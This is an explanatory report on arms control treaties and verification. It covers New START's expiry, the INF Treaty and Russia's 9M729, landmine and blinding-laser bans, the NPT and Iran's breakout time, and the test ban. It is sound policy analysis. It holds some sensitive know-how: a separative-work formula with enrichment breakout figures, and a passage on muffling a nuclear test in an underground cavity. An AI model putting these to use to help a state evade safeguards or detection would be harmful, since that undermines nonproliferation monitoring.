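Anderson and McDonald attribute the focus on launchers to what each side could see. From the late 1960s, each side could count the other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite. A warhead is only about as tall as a person and is stored in a guarded bunker, so counting stored warheads would require inspectors to enter some of the most secret buildings in either country. Military planners also worried less about stored warheads because they pose no immediate threat.

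In 1997 the two governments agreed in principle that a START III treaty should count the weapons themselves, but they never concluded one. No treaty has required either country to count or reduce its whole stockpile. Anderson and McDonald proposed requiring stockpile cuts of 20 per cent every ten years, starting with warheads already awaiting dismantlement. Inspectors would visit storage sites only rarely, which would give governments a reason to keep spare warheads away from the missile bases.

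In early 2025 the Federation of American Scientists estimated that the United States had about 1,930 warheads in storage, more than New START allowed it to deploy. American missiles also had room for many of them. Each of the 400 land-based Minuteman missiles carried one warhead, and about half could take three, leaving room for 400 more. The roughly 240 missiles on deployed Trident submarines carried four or five warheads each on average and could hold eight, leaving room for roughly 800 more. Russia also had spare warheads and room on its larger missiles. The Federation estimated in 2023 that both deployed arsenals would approximately double if the two countries loaded everything to capacity.

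Loading bombers would be quickest and might take days, because their weapons are stored at or near the bases. Submarines would have to come into port in turn, which would take months. Crews would have to open the Minuteman silos one at a time, and analysts generally expect this to take a year or more.

A treaty that caps only deployed weapons therefore allows a fast breakout. The two governments accepted this partly because both had reserves, so either could match any warheads the other loaded. Submarines at sea gave more reassurance. The Pentagon told Congress in 2012 that Russia could not gain a significant military advantage by breaking out of New START, mainly because American submarines would survive an attack and could retaliate. A country with a small or vulnerable force would have less reason to accept such a treaty.

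### The expiry of New START

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In February 2021 Presidents Biden and Putin extended the treaty by five years, the longest extension it allowed, but inspections never resumed. Russia blocked them in August 2022, and in February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation while promising to respect the treaty's limits. The United States then stopped sending Russia data on US forces.

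Satellites could still count silos and submarines, but they could not show how many warheads each missile carried. A State Department report in January 2025 said that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for parts of 2024. With inspections, the United States could have checked this on individual missiles.

New START had no provision for a second extension. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to its ceilings for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two governments had reached no formal agreement when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day Trump rejected an extension and called for a new and better treaty. Six days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Russia could drop this political promise without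 notice, and the promise did not bring back inspections.

### The INF Treaty and the value of zero

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned the United States and the Soviet Union from possessing, producing or flight-testing ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. The treaty did not cover the warheads, which each country could remove before destroying the missiles.

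A total ban is easier to monitor than a ceiling because every missile of the banned type is illegal. Suppose a treaty allows Arvia 100 missiles and it keeps 120. Belland's satellites have an 80 per cent chance of spotting each missile on a given day, which is far higher than the real chance of spotting weapons that move and hide. Belland will see 96 on average. It will see more than 100, which would prove a violation, on only about 15 per cent of days. It must also be sure that it has not counted any missile twice.

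Now suppose the treaty allows none and Arvia hides 20. Even if Belland has only a 5 per cent chance of spotting each one in a given month, the chance that it sees at least one that month is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, and one is enough to show cheating. New START gave inspectors part of this advantage without a ban, because every missile had a registered serial number and a single missile without one would have been evidence of cheating.

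As in the earlier missile example, a ban on possession makes breakout take longer. The ban on flight tests lengthens it further, because no army would rely on a missile it had never flown. The treaty did not forbid research or design. Its restrictions began at a stage that others could observe, close to where the ABM negotiators had drawn the line.

The ban on production was harder to check. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that was legal but had a similar first stage. The Soviet Union let American inspectors live beside the factory and monitor what left it, and the United States accepted Soviet inspectors at a plant in Utah. Anderson and McDonald describe the INF Treaty as the first nuclear arms treaty with on-site inspections. After the inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided,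 each country relied on its own satellites and other intelligence.

### The Russian 9M729 missile

A single sighting proves a violation only if the observer can tell that the missile belongs to the banned class. The class was defined by range, which an observer cannot see from the outside.

The treaty also allowed some missiles that closely resembled the banned ones. Either country could have cruise missiles of any range on ships and aircraft, and could test these from a fixed launcher on land. It could also have ground-launched missiles that flew less than 500 kilometres. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, accused Russia of combining these permissions to develop a mobile cruise missile with a forbidden range, the 9M729. He said Russia had first flown it well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired it over a shorter distance from a mobile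 one. Each test might have looked lawful on its own.

The United States had publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014 but did not name the missile until late 2017, which made the charge hard for others to assess. Russia denied the charge. In January 2019 it showed journalists and foreign military officials a launcher and the missile's tube, and said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres. The display could not settle the question because range depends on the fuel and engine inside the missile. Russia's main counter-accusation was that American launchers in Romania, built to fire missile-defence interceptors, could also fire Tomahawk cruise missiles.

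NATO's members backed the American accusation in December 2018, but the alliance published little of the evidence. The accusation was probably true. If Russia's explanation were correct, the United States would have mistaken a missile with a range of 480 kilometres for one that flew much further, even though American intelligence had followed the tests for years.

The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later it launched a Tomahawk from the ground in California, and the missile flew more than 500 kilometres, a range the treaty had prohibited for land-based missiles. The United States could test a banned system so soon because the treaty had allowed a nearly identical missile at sea. Fielding one took longer, and the army first sent its new launcher abroad in 2024, to the Philippines.

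Russia had promised not to deploy such missiles in a region unless American ones appeared there first, but in August 2025 it said it no longer considered itself bound. That October, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed to Reuters that Russia had used the 9M729 against his country. A second senior official, who was not named, said Russia had launched 23 of the missiles since August. Ukrainian officials said one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres.

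## Landmines and blinding lasers, where use was restricted or the weapon banned

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on or touches it. The missile treaties covered expensive weapons that two governments could count, but a mine can cost a few dollars, and by the 1990s armies all over the world had stocks of them. Mines also stay dangerous for decades after the army that laid them leaves. In 1996 governments adopted a treaty that set rules for using anti-personnel mines, and in 1997 they adopted another that banned them. Many countries joined both.

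### The 1996 rules for laying mines

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, has separate protocols for particular weapons. Protocol II restricted the use of mines, but it did not cover civil wars like those that left Cambodia and Angola full of mines. In May 1996 governments extended the protocol to civil wars and tightened its rules.

Under the amended protocol, armies may still make, store and lay anti-personnel mines, but they may not aim them at civilians or scatter them indiscriminately. They must record where they put the mines and clear them after the fighting. Every anti-personnel mine must give a metal detector a signal at least as strong as that from 8 grams of iron. If soldiers lay long-lived mines by hand, they must mark, fence and guard the minefield.

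Mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves, and no more than 10 per cent may fail to do so within 30 days. A backup must disable those that fail, so that no more than one in 1,000 of all the mines scattered still works after 120 days. If Arvia scattered 10,000 of these mines, the rules would allow up to 1,000 to be intact after 30 days and up to 10 to still work after 120 days.

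The protocol let states put off the rules on detection and self-destruction for up to nine years. The duty to fence and guard a minefield lapses if the enemy drives the army out of the area, which is when civilians are least likely to know where the mines are. The protocol also has no inspectors.

### Why campaigners wanted a total ban

Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) says the 1996 talks had modest results because every state had to agree, including those that used mines most. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental organisations formed in 1992, wanted a complete ban.

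Campaigners doubted that soldiers under fire would fence minefields and draw accurate maps. A farmer may step on an illegally laid mine ten years later, when nobody can say who put it there. Rules on use also let armies keep stocks of mines, which they can lay in a hurry or lose to rebels. In 1925 diplomats had banned only the use of gas because they could not see how to police its production. The campaigners concluded that nobody could police the use of mines, so states had to give up the mines themselves.

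In October 1996 Canada hosted a conference in Ottawa, where its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to negotiate and sign a ban on anti-personnel mines by the end of 1997. Austrian diplomats had brought a draft but did not formally circulate it until November (United Nations, 2010). Ninety-seven governments endorsed negotiations based on the draft in June 1997, and 89 states adopted the finished text in Oslo that September (lagen.nu).

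In Oslo, the United States asked for an exception for Korea and a right to withdraw if its national interests were threatened. The conference refused, and the United States did not sign. Supporters of the ban got a strict treaty by leaving the consensus talks, but the United States, Russia, China and India did not join it. All four later accepted the 1996 protocol.

### What the Ottawa Convention requires

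Article 1 of UNMAS's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* requires each party "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain or transfer anti-personnel mines. The definition covers any mine "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", including home-made ones, but not mines that a soldier sets off by remote control. The ban also excludes anti-vehicle mines, even those with a device that explodes when someone tampers with them.

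| | Amended mines protocol, 1996 | Ottawa Convention, 1997 | Blinding lasers protocol, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Restricted | Banned | Banned |
| Transfer | Banned for mines that break the rules and to armed groups | Banned | Banned |
| Development, production, possession | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |
| Clearing up | After active hostilities end | Stocks within 4 years, minefields within 10 | None |
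| Notice to leave | One year | Six months | One year |

The other parties can extend the deadline for clearing minefields, but not the one for destroying stocks. A party may keep a few mines to train its deminers. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) counted 62 parties that did so. Bangladesh and Finland each kept more than 12,000.

Parties report every year on their stocks, minefields and destruction programmes. The convention has no permanent inspectors, but a party that suspects another of a violation can send it questions through the UN Secretary-General and should receive an answer within 28 days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, a majority of the parties at a meeting can send up to nine experts to investigate.

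Thailand used this procedure in July 2025, after mines injured several of its soldiers on the Cambodian border. It accused Cambodia, also a party, of laying new mines. Cambodia replied in October that the mines were old, but this did not settle the dispute. A British specialist who studied photographs of the mines judged that they had been in the ground for a few months at most.

### Stocks, casualties and continued use

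The convention took effect on 1 March 1999. It has 162 parties, and 94 of them have destroyed their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Greece should have destroyed its stocks by 2008 and Ukraine by 2010, but both still have some. Thirty-two parties have cleared all their known minefields, most recently Croatia in March 2026.

Recorded casualties from mines and other explosives left behind by war fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 3,500 in 2013. They have since risen to 6,279 in 2024 and 6,929 in 2025. Civilians made up at least 84 per cent of the 2025 casualties.

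These totals are a poor measure of whether parties are keeping the convention, because they include casualties from unexploded shells and bombs. Improvised mines, mostly the work of armed groups, caused 2,077 of the 2024 casualties, and factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540. Half of the 2025 casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which have never joined the convention. Syria's total rose by more than half, mainly because people were returning to land that was already mined, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

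The campaign's 2026 report confirmed that Ukraine had used anti-personnel mines, as had four states outside the treaty, Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea. Armed groups also laid them, some in states that are party to the treaty, such as Colombia. *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that researchers found images suggesting that American aircraft had scattered anti-vehicle mines over Iran in March 2026. The system in the images normally scatters anti-personnel mines as well, but the United States has not confirmed using it.

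The rules on use have worked less well in Ukraine. Russia is a party to the 1996 protocol, yet its forces have laid at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine there since 2022. This is the most extensive use of mines in decades, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026). Investigators rarely have access to the front, so they struggle to show which Russian minefields break the protocol. To show that Ukraine broke the Ottawa Convention, they need only show that it laid an anti-personnel mine.

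### Why five countries left

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the convention. They said the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland followed two weeks later. These five countries became the first to withdraw. The three Baltic states gave notice in June 2025 and left that December, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Finland and Poland gave notice later that summer, so Finland left in January 2026 and Poland in February.

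A country that is at war when its six months' notice of withdrawal runs out must remain in the convention until the war ends. The negotiators wanted to stop governments from abandoning the ban when they were most tempted to use mines, but the rule also gives a government that fears war a reason to leave early. If Belland gives notice and Arvia invades five months later, Belland must fight the whole war without mines. Finland's prime minister said in April 2025 that his country faced no immediate military threat and that leaving would let it prepare.

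Some within the armed forces disputed the military case for leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. The commander of Latvia's forces said in January 2024 that more efficient weapons were available, and that minefields did little against mechanised troops and needed constant watching. Estonia's commander told parliament in December 2024 that the country could defend itself without leaving. The Finnish military had said in 2022 that it did not consider anti-personnel mines a critical capability.

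Anti-personnel mines probably have some military value, because they make it harder for soldiers on foot to clear a path through anti-vehicle mines, but nobody has measured how much. Russian minefields helped to stop Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, which supporters of withdrawal could cite, but Russia used anti-personnel mines there alongside anti-vehicle mines, trenches and artillery. In Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu* (2026), Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International complains that nobody produced data during Poland's withdrawal showing that anti-personnel mines had held back Russian troops.

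### How long it takes to rebuild a stock

Finland and Poland both joined the convention in 2012, and each destroyed a stock of about a million mines. Finland now plans to start making a million new ones in 2028, about three years after announcing that it would leave. Poland wants almost 15 million from its own manufacturers, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Polish production could begin at the end of 2026, about 21 months after the ministers' statement. Lithuania has discussed joint production with Poland and Ukraine.

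The ban on possession has therefore delayed rearmament well beyond the notice period. An army that had kept its mines, as the 1996 rules allow, could have laid them immediately. The five countries remain parties to the 1996 protocol, so its rules on marking, recording and self-destruction still apply to any mines they lay.

The delay can be much shorter in wartime, because a simple mine does not need a specialised factory. Ukraine has made some with 3D printers and dropped others from drones. Although the convention forbids its parties to acquire mines, Ukraine also obtained them from the United States, which announced two transfers in late 2024.

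### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty

Ukraine told the United Nations on 18 July 2025 that it was suspending the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, until the end of its war with Russia. It could not withdraw while the war continued, and the convention does not mention suspension.

Ukraine invoked a rule in the general law of treaties that allows a state to suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. It said it had joined the convention in reliance on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it.

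The International Campaign to Ban Landmines replies that the convention applies "under any circumstances", forbids reservations and does not allow withdrawal during a war. It also argues that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, Ukraine's legal basis, rules out the plea in armed conflict. That goes too far, because the relevant article provides only that the Vienna Convention does not prejudge how war affects treaties. The stronger argument is that the drafters of the Ottawa Convention expected parties to be at war and set rules for leaving in that case, so a war, even a war of aggression, is not the unforeseen change that the plea requires.

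In 2011 the UN's International Law Commission proposed that a state defending itself may suspend treaties that hinder its defence, but not treaties meant to apply in war. Ukraine's suspension of the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, is almost certainly invalid. Other parties have objected, but the convention provides no penalty for a violation and Ukraine has continued to use mines.

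### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition scatters many small bomblets, and those that fail to explode can act like landmines. As with the Ottawa landmine treaty, supporters of a ban negotiated outside the forum that required consensus. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008, bans use, development, production, possession and transfer, and gives parties eight years to destroy their stocks. It exempts some weapons with fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet can find its own target and disable itself.

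Daase and Kuhn (2025), in *The Foundations of Arms Control*, judge that neither the Convention on Cluster Munitions nor the mine ban has curbed widespread use of these weapons in Ukraine. The criticism is weak for cluster munitions, because neither Russia nor Ukraine has joined that convention. Lithuania left it in March 2025, before any state had left the mine ban.

### Blinding lasers

Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in October 1995, bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. It also bans transferring them to anyone, but a state may develop, make and store them. A later amendment to the Rome Statute made using one in armed conflict a war crime for states that accept the amendment.

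The protocol defines permanent blindness as an incurable and seriously disabling loss of sight, equivalent to vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes. A person with 20/200 vision must stand 20 feet away to read what someone with normal sight can read from 200. The ban protects the naked eye and eyes behind ordinary glasses. It does not clearly protect the eyes of a soldier looking through binoculars or a gunsight. Lasers that dazzle temporarily, measure distances or guide bombs remain legal, and the protocol does not cover blindness they cause by accident.

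No state has openly used a blinding laser in war since the ban. Scharre and Lamberth call the ban a remarkable success so far and think its simplicity helped, since every army knows what it may not do. The ban is less simple than it sounds, because it depends on what a designer intended, and a powerful range-finder can also damage eyes. But it let armies keep all the lasers they valued, so they gave up little by complying.

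A blinding laser would also give an army little that a rifle does not. Because the gain is so small, public disgust alone may deter an attack. A state therefore does not need its own blinding lasers to deter an enemy from using them. States may legally possess these lasers, but they have not stockpiled them as they did gas after the 1925 ban on its use.

In 1995 the United States was preparing to produce a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes, and a Chinese company was advertising another at arms fairs. The Pentagon cancelled its weapon the same month that governments adopted the protocol banning blinding lasers. No army had yet trained units around such weapons or relied on them in its plans, so few officers had a reason to defend them. Landmines, by contrast, had been in service for generations when governments tried to ban them.

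Armies are now fielding much stronger lasers to shoot down drones. These lasers could blind a bystander, but the protocol allows them because they are not designed to blind people. It requires only that armies take all feasible precautions against permanently blinding people.

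## Nuclear weapons, where acquiring and testing are banned

Nuclear weapons are far more valuable to armies than blinding lasers, which they gave up with little loss. The plants that make fuel for power stations can also make the material for bombs, and few governments in the 1960s would have signed a treaty that kept them out of nuclear energy. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, therefore lets most states hold materials and plants that could be used to make a bomb, under inspection, but forbids them to make one.

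### What the NPT forbids and allows

The Astana Times' *NPT Nuclear Talks Enter Final Stretch in New York* (2026) outlines the terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty recognises five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), and every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and all parties commit to pursuing disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

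Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids non-nuclear-weapon states "to manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons, but does not mention research or development. William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, told the Senate in 1968 that manufacture included building a prototype or making parts useful only in a bomb. He said that enriching uranium for a peaceful programme would not break the treaty, provided that inspectors could check it.

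Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent and weapons about 90 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The same centrifuges can produce both reactor fuel and weapons material.

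Article III requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, a system of reports and inspections run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state reports its nuclear material and the design of its plants, and inspectors check that no material is missing. *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Mian, Patton and Glaser, 2017) counted 172 such states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. Of all states, 124 had accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The five nuclear powers admit inspectors voluntarily, to selected facilities.

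### How long one bomb's worth takes

The IAEA uses a "significant quantity" to decide how much missing material matters. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's “Significant Quantity”* quotes the definition as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. Analysts usually measure Iran's breakout time as the time it would need to produce that amount.

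The time depends on how much uranium Iran starts with, how enriched it is, and how many centrifuges are available. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units:

work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

F, P and W are the kilograms of uranium fed in, produced and discarded, and f, p and w are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. The time needed, in years, is the work divided by what the centrifuges can do in a year.

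The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. It could keep up to 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, enriched to 3.67 per cent. That much gas contains about 203 kilograms of uranium. At 0.9 units of enrichment work per centrifuge a year, a common estimate for this type, the centrifuges together do about 4,550 units a year.

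| Starting material | Work for one weapon | Time with 5,060 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium only | 5,360 units | 14 months |
| The 203 kg the deal allowed, plus natural uranium | 4,420 units | Nearly 12 months |
| 43 kg enriched to 60 per cent | 85 units | One week |

The first two rows are based on discarded uranium that still contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235, and the last is based on 5 per cent. None of the three includes the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges. The second row is close to the deal's aim of about a year. American officials had estimated the time before the deal at two or three months. Doubling the number of centrifuges would halve every figure.

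The last row is so short because most enrichment work comes at the start. A plant that begins with natural uranium must process about six tonnes of it to get enough for one bomb, while the 43 kilograms at 60 per cent contain only about 17 kilograms of unwanted uranium.

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018. Iran began exceeding its limits the next year and started enriching uranium to 60 per cent in 2021. The IAEA estimated in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that Iran had 440.9 kilograms at that level by 13 June 2025. This contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten weapons by the agency's measure. In May 2025, the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Iran could probably produce enough for its first weapon in less than a week.

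Ynet's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says* notes that the IAEA's guidelines call for checking highly enriched uranium every month. Iran could therefore have finished a week's work between two checks. In practice, inspectors were in Iranian plants almost daily before June 2025 and would probably have noticed. But other governments would have had only days to respond, whereas the 2015 deal was meant to give them months.

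Some critics think the IAEA's thresholds for how much nuclear material a weapon requires are too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reports a proposal to cut the thresholds for plutonium and highly enriched uranium about eightfold. On that basis, Iran's stock would be enough for more than 80 weapons. But the lower thresholds are based on what a skilled designer would need, and a country making its first bomb would probably need more.

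### Material, weapon and violation

To build a bomb, a state with enough enriched uranium must still convert it from gas to metal, machine a core, surround the core with explosives that compress it evenly, and release neutrons at the right instant. To put the weapon on a missile, the state must also make it small enough to fit and tough enough to survive the flight.

In May 2026 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, told senators that Iran could turn its stock into weapons-grade uranium "in a small number of weeks", according to JNS's *Iran ‘frighteningly close’ to weapons-grade uranium, US energy secretary says*. Particle News' summary of another American estimate that month, *U.S. Intelligence Says Iran’s Nuclear Breakout Time Remains Unchanged*, gave nine to twelve months. Both estimates could be right, because the longer one also covers building a usable device. They are also uncertain,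 because inspectors have not seen Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021 and cannot say how many centrifuges it has.

Enriching uranium to 60 per cent did not in itself break the NPT, which sets no limit on enrichment. No other state without nuclear weapons was doing it, and Iran had little civilian need for the material. UN Security Council resolutions from 2006 had also ordered Iran to stop enriching. The 2015 deal suspended those resolutions, and European governments brought them back in September 2025, although Iran, Russia and China dispute that those governments had the right to do so.

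On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached the inspection rules in its safeguards agreement by failing since 2019 to explain nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites. It did not find that Iran was making a weapon. CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile* reports that the agency had "no indication" of a systematic weapons programme before the strikes, though it believes Iran ran an organised one until 2003.

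Work on the bomb's other parts would be better evidence of a violation than enrichment, because such work has few civilian uses. Mian and colleagues cite a Carnegie Endowment list that includes machining uranium into hemispheres and modifying a missile to carry a nuclear warhead. Such work is also harder to find, because safeguards track uranium and plutonium, and a computer model of an implosion, for example, uses neither.

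A state can also prepare to build nuclear weapons while it is a party to the treaty and then withdraw. The NPT allows withdrawal on three months' notice, on much the same grounds as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. North Korea, which was already in breach of its safeguards agreement, invoked this clause in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) argues that Iran's leaders probably thought being near the nuclear threshold helped them in the first months of the regional war that began in October 2023, but that the programme ultimately made the country less secure. Israel and the United States bombed Iran when it could build a weapon but had not done so. Other governments might conclude that they should either stay further from the threshold or cross it quickly, as North Korea did.

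### Iran after the strikes

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the board's vote, and the United States joined on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then operating. Inspectors had not yet visited a fourth, at Isfahan. Iran had declared it on 12 June and the first inspection was due on 13 June, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was.

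The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. An agreement reached in Cairo that September let them back into some undamaged sites, but Iran cancelled it in November. Early in 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and the heavy fighting wound down in April. Since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station.

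On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls Council action unlikely, because Russia and China voted against reporting Iran and can veto any measure.

The agency could not rule out in its November report that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Inspectors could not locate the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent or another 8,600 kilograms enriched to lower levels. The agency has said it believes more than 200 kilograms of the 60 per cent uranium is at one site, which would be nearly enough for five weapons.

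Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while it is under threat of attack. Russia and China joined it that month in asking for guarantees against further strikes, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. The IAEA replies that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Iran's argument has some merit for the bombed plants, which may be dangerous to enter, but it does not explain why inspectors cannot visit the Tehran research reactor, which the agency lists among the sites undamaged in the June 2025 attacks.

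The bombing has probably lengthened the time Iran would need to make a weapon, since it has fewer working plants. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, said in November 2025 that the strikes had delayed Iran considerably, although it could rebuild. But other governments are also less able to notice if Iran starts making a weapon. In early June 2025 they knew how much uranium it had and could expect to hear of a diversion within days. They now have to rely on satellites and spies, and it is unclear whether the Isfahan plant is working.

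### What a test ban can stop

Other states can detect a nuclear test more easily than any other part of a weapon's development. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and a 1974 agreement limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size. It cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and nine have not, including the United States and China. Russia cancelled its ratification in 2023.

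The treaty's monitoring network already works, with more than 300 stations that include seismometers in the ground, microphones in the oceans, sensors for very low-pitched sound in the air, and samplers for radioactive particles and gas. Its designers wanted it to detect a one-kiloton explosion anywhere, and in many regions it can detect smaller ones. North Korea's first test was smaller than a kiloton, and more than 20 of the network's seismic stations recorded it. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon. The xenon was important evidence because analysts can use seismic waves to tell an explosion from an earthquake, but not to tell whether the explosion was nuclear.

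A very small test could go undetected. A state might also hide a larger one by setting it off in a big underground cavity, which can weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to about 70, so a one-kiloton explosion could look like one of 14 tonnes. The state would have to hide the excavated rock from satellites and keep radioactive gas from leaking. On-site inspections could settle a suspicious case, but the treaty provides for them only once it is in force.

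A test ban does not stop a state from building a simple bomb. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design, because firing one piece of uranium into another was almost certain to work. South Africa built six uranium bombs and never exploded one. A state can also test an implosion design with ordinary uranium in place of the weapons-grade core, which produces only a chemical explosion. But without nuclear tests, a beginner would struggle to develop a hydrogen bomb small enough for a missile.

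The test ban favours states that have already tested, above all the United States, which has data from more than a thousand tests. It maintains its warheads with computer simulations and with experiments that squeeze plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. It considers these experiments lawful under the 1996 treaty. India complained about this advantage when it refused to sign.

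President Trump has said he intends to resume nuclear testing because other countries are testing, according to The Straits Times' *Crunch nuclear proliferation meeting at UN amid raging global wars*. North Korea is the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon this century. China has tested about 45 times, so it would probably learn more than the United States from a new round.

### The treaty that bans every stage

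The NPT's parties have failed to agree on a final document at three review conferences in a row, most recently in May 2026. The treaty's promise of disarmament has no deadline, and the nine nuclear-armed states had about 12,200 warheads in January 2025. Governments frustrated by this adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017, and it took effect in January 2021. It bans developing, testing, producing, possessing, transferring, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons. UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026) counts 75 parties and 26 further signatories, none of which has nuclear weapons.

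Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons expect it to work slowly, by making the weapons shameful to own, as they believe the Ottawa Convention did for anti-personnel mines. The treaty completely bans its members from using nuclear weapons, a ban the International Court of Justice could not find in general international law in 1996. The United States, Britain and France said in 2017 that the treaty ignores the threats that make deterrence necessary. It has so far had little effect on the nuclear powers, and their arsenals are growing.

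Critics of the treaty's verification rules object that members need only keep the safeguards they had when it took effect. The treaty does not require them to accept the Additional Protocol. The IAEA has said of Iran that, without the Protocol, it cannot credibly rule out undeclared nuclear work. Before the treaty was finished, Mian and colleagues proposed that members accept the strictest safeguards available. The criticism is fair, but the NPT does not require the Protocol either, so the new treaty has not lowered the standard. Nearly all the states that negotiated it already had comprehensive safeguards agreements.

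The treaty is vaguer about how a nuclear power would disarm. It requires an agreed plan and a competent international authority to check the work, but does not name the authority. Supporters say nobody can write detailed rules before knowing which country will use them, because arsenals range from a few dozen warheads to several thousand. Members were discussing a verification mechanism at their first review conference in New York, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. The conference was due to end on 4 December 2026.

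South Africa's experience suggests how hard it could be to verify disarmament. The country dismantled its six bombs in secret, joined the NPT in 1991 and admitted two years later that it had built them. Inspectors found no sign that anything was missing, but the IAEA did not conclude until 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Mian and colleagues think that repeating this verification with the American and Russian arsenals could take decades, and that inspectors should watch the dismantling as it happens.

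Even a perfectly verified ban would leave former nuclear powers with the knowledge and much of the material to make nuclear weapons. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1997 that such a state could make a dozen simple bombs "in as little as a few months". Mian and colleagues therefore suggested also banning highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium for any purpose. In 2017 the world had about 510 tonnes of separated plutonium, enough for more than 60,000 weapons at the IAEA's figure of eight kilograms each. Unless states gave up both materials, a disarmed United States or Russia would be closer to being able to build a bomb than Iran was under the 2015 deal.

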